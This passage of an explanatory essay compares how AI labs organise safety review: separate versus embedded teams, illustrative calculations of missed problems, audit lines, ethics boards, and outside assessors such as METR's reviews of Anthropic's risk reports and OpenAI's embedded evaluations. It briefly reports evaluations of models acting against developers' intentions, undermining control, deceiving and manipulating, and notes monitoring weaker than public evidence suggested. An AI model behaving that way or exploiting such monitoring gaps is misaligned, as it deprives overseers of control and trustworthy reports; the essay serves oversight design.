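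However, all three reviewers work for the product manager, whose bonus depends on how much people use the companion. The manager also decides whether to start or stop the test. US officials warn hospitals about a similar conflict, saying that compliance officers should not report to the lawyers or the finance chief.

The reviewers have also spent months on a team that treats longer conversations as success, so they may not see a man talking until three in the morning as a warning. Someone working on another product may have seen the same pattern a year earlier, but the lab has no central team to connect the two cases. The email goes to the product team, which has two weeks left to produce good results.

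The policy writer Dean Ball argued for embedding in May 2024, just after OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, he argues that a separate safety team easily becomes an internal regulator. Engineers come to see it as an opponent and may discount its warnings even when they are right. Safety staff raised concerns before the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia broke apart, but NASA ignored them, partly because it treated safety as a formality.

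Ball also thinks separate teams become short-sighted. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, safety staff concentrated on regulations and employees' conduct and neglected the larger dangers. Ball accepts that all four disasters had complex causes. In AI, safety work is also hard to separate from other research. Training models on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also made ChatGPT useful enough to sell.

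The shuttle disasters are weak evidence for embedding, because people had noticed the danger and managers overruled them. Some of the strongest objections to launching Challenger came from engineers at the company that made its booster rockets, and they did no better than a separate safety team would have. After Columbia, the investigators recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs, which is nearly the opposite of embedding.

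Ball's point about short-sightedness is stronger. The lab's separate safety team tested single conversations because it always had. But a merged team would have even more to keep track of, so the argument counts against merging too.

A reader who commented on Hyperdimensional objected that Superalignment was a research project, not a watchdog, so closing it is weak evidence about whether watchdogs work. Ball agrees that some central oversight is essential, so Ball's position is close to Microsoft's mix of embedded specialists and a central office. Under that arrangement, embedded reviewers would improve the companion's design, and someone outside the product team would decide whether a million people should get it.

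### Counting missed problems

Whether separate teams miss more than a merged team depends largely on how many problems fall between them. Some illustrative percentages show how much.

Suppose a merged team misses 20% of problems. Two separate teams also miss 20% each, but both review everything and their mistakes are independent, so they both miss only 4% of the problems that reach them (0.2 × 0.2). However, a share of problems, g, reaches neither team. The total share missed is then:

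g + (1 − g) × 0.04

If g is 5%, the separate teams miss 8.8% of all problems, compared with the merged team's 20%. The two arrangements miss the same share when g is about 17%, and above that the merged team does better.

The two teams' mistakes are probably not independent, because both teams read the same proposal and work for the same company. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% of the problems that reach them get past both teams, instead of 4%. Separation then catches more problems than merging only if g is below about 9%.

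A lab might also assign each problem to only one team instead of funding two full reviews. Specialists who concentrate on their own subject might miss just 10%. With this strict split, separation is better when g is under about 11%.

| Problems that reach neither team (g) | Merged team misses | Two full reviews, independent mistakes | Two full reviews, correlation of 0.5 | Strict split between specialists |
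|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4% | 12% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% | 8.8% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 13.6% | 20.8% | 19% |
| 20% | 20% | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28% |

Nobody knows g for a real lab. Schuett points out that a public database lists many AI incidents, some of them severe, but that no public data show how many came from gaps. A lab could go back through its own incidents, but to estimate g it would also have to count the problems its reviewers caught. If g is 10% and two independent teams review everything else, gaps cause nearly three quarters of the missed problems (10 of the 13.6 missed per 100). A manager who saw only the incidents might conclude that separation had failed, even though it missed fewer problems than a merged team would.

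Two full reviews do better in this calculation mostly because two groups look at each problem. A merged team could get some of that benefit if two members reviewed every product without consulting each other. Either way, the lab pays for twice as much reviewing. Schuett thinks companies should accept duplicated work when a catastrophe is possible. That seems right for a model that can write computer viruses, but it may be excessive for a new set of voices.

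The joint decision can get the best result, but only if the teams form their own views first. Suppose swapping reports cuts g from 10% to 4%. If the teams' mistakes stay independent, they miss 7.8% of problems. If they talk so early that their mistakes become correlated at 0.5, they miss 15.5%, more than the 13.6% they missed before swapping reports. Stanford's review panel sensibly has its members rate each proposal before they meet.

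### Paying somebody to look for gaps

Schuett recommends that AI companies adopt the "three lines of defense", a way of dividing responsibility for risk that is common in finance and aviation. The people who build a product are the first line and are responsible for its risks. Specialists in the second line help and challenge them. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether everyone else is doing their job and report directly to the board of directors. The EU's code of practice for AI divides the work in much the same way.

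An auditor at the fictional lab could list what might go wrong with the companion, ask which team had examined each item, and find that none had examined "effects over several weeks". This might take her two days and would not require testing the companion. The audit would work with separate teams and would also show what a merged team had neglected.

This depends on her thinking of the item. Schuett accepts that able and willing staff matter as much as the structure, and found no good studies of whether the three lines model reduces harm. In a 2015 survey, 75% of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organization followed it, but popularity is weak evidence that it works. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers perceived a larger fall in risk in units that auditors had examined. That is slightly better evidence, although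 the managers may have perceived a fall in risk that didn't happen.

Critics say that the model is expensive and gives companies a false sense of security. Schuett quotes two of them as saying that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The specialists may also not realize they see only what the product team chooses to show them. The lab's auditor would have the same problem if the product team's plan left out how long the companion kept its notes.

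Schuett also advises companies not to rely on their ethics and technical safety teams as the second line, because these teams rarely consider themselves responsible for managing risk. That advice is out of date for safety teams, which now run tests that labs use to decide on releases, but it may still apply to ethics teams.

### A board that can refuse

After a team notices a problem, executives still have to act on it. If separate teams miss 8.8% of problems and executives ignore half of the rest, about 54% of all problems reach users. If a merged team missed 20% but executives acted on everything it raised, only 20% would reach users.

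*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, considers how a company could give reviewers more influence. The paper uses "ethics board" for any group meant to promote a company's ethical behavior, so the board need not resemble the committees that approve medical research. Such a board could review releases for both ethics and safety, which would merge the two reviews near the top of a lab even if the teams below stayed separate.

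The strongest version is a separate legal entity whose contract with the company makes its decisions binding. Its members could refuse the companion without risking their jobs at the lab. But the company could still break the contract and accept the penalty, and the members, as outsiders, would take longer to learn how the lab works. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to give up so much control. In 2023 the only binding example they found was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram.

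An internal board gets information more easily, but executives can disband it, and its members have less protection if they give unwelcome advice. Outside boards that only advise have also struggled. Google closed one a week after announcing it, after protests about some of its members. Nine of the 11 members of the advisory board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

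A board also has to be able to act quickly. Axon's board met officially twice a year, with other contact in between, and Google's planned to meet four times. The companion's test lasts six weeks, so a board on either schedule could miss it entirely unless its members could call an emergency meeting. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board that requires too large a majority, or too many members present, may be unable to decide anything.

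They also worry that other teams will assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch what they miss. This could easily cancel the benefit of a second review. If g is 5% and two independent reviewers each become careless enough to miss 40% of problems instead of 20%, together they miss 20.2%, about the same as one careful merged team.

### Outside assessors

Internal reviewers also share their company's habits and depend on it for their pay. Outside reviewers can help with both problems, though Schuett sees them as an addition to internal auditors, not a replacement. Outsiders may lack context, companies may not want to show them secrets, and an ordinary audit covers only one point in time.

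Two reviews by METR, the outside evaluator involved in one of the disputed dismissals at OpenAI, show how much access matters. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because its safeguards were strong. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

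The reviewers called their October review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, though the reviewers made small changes after hearing its comments.

In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI that speeds up research was very low. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR saw much more non-public data for a review later that year, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Lab staff could have reached the same conclusion, but outsiders had less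 to lose by publishing it.

OpenAI has gone further by letting outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, introduced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their staff are "embedded" because they work on OpenAI's premises or systems, but they remain employed by their own organizations, unlike the reviewers in the companion's product team.

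Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI provides computing power but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of OpenAI's board will get the full findings. Transluce can also complain directly to that committee, so an executive can't settle every disagreement without the committee's knowledge.

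Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Under a further condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

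METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access is not comparable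 to an employee's, so the critics are right that OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised, though it has given these assessors more access than outsiders usually get.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear way to escalate concerns. A six-week pilot falls well short of that, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

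At the fictional lab, an assessor who studied the tests for manipulation might notice that every one consisted of a single conversation, which both internal teams had missed. But unless the assessor could warn somebody immediately, the problem would first appear in a report written after six weeks, when the companion's test was already over. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

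The assessments at OpenAI also deal almost entirely with safety. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside testers help protect against blind spots. However, none of the four organizations is responsible for judging whether a lab should sell a companion that remembers people's moods, or to whom. For that, the lab would need to invite different people, such as psychologists who treat depression and people with Parkinson's disease, to try the companion before the test begins.
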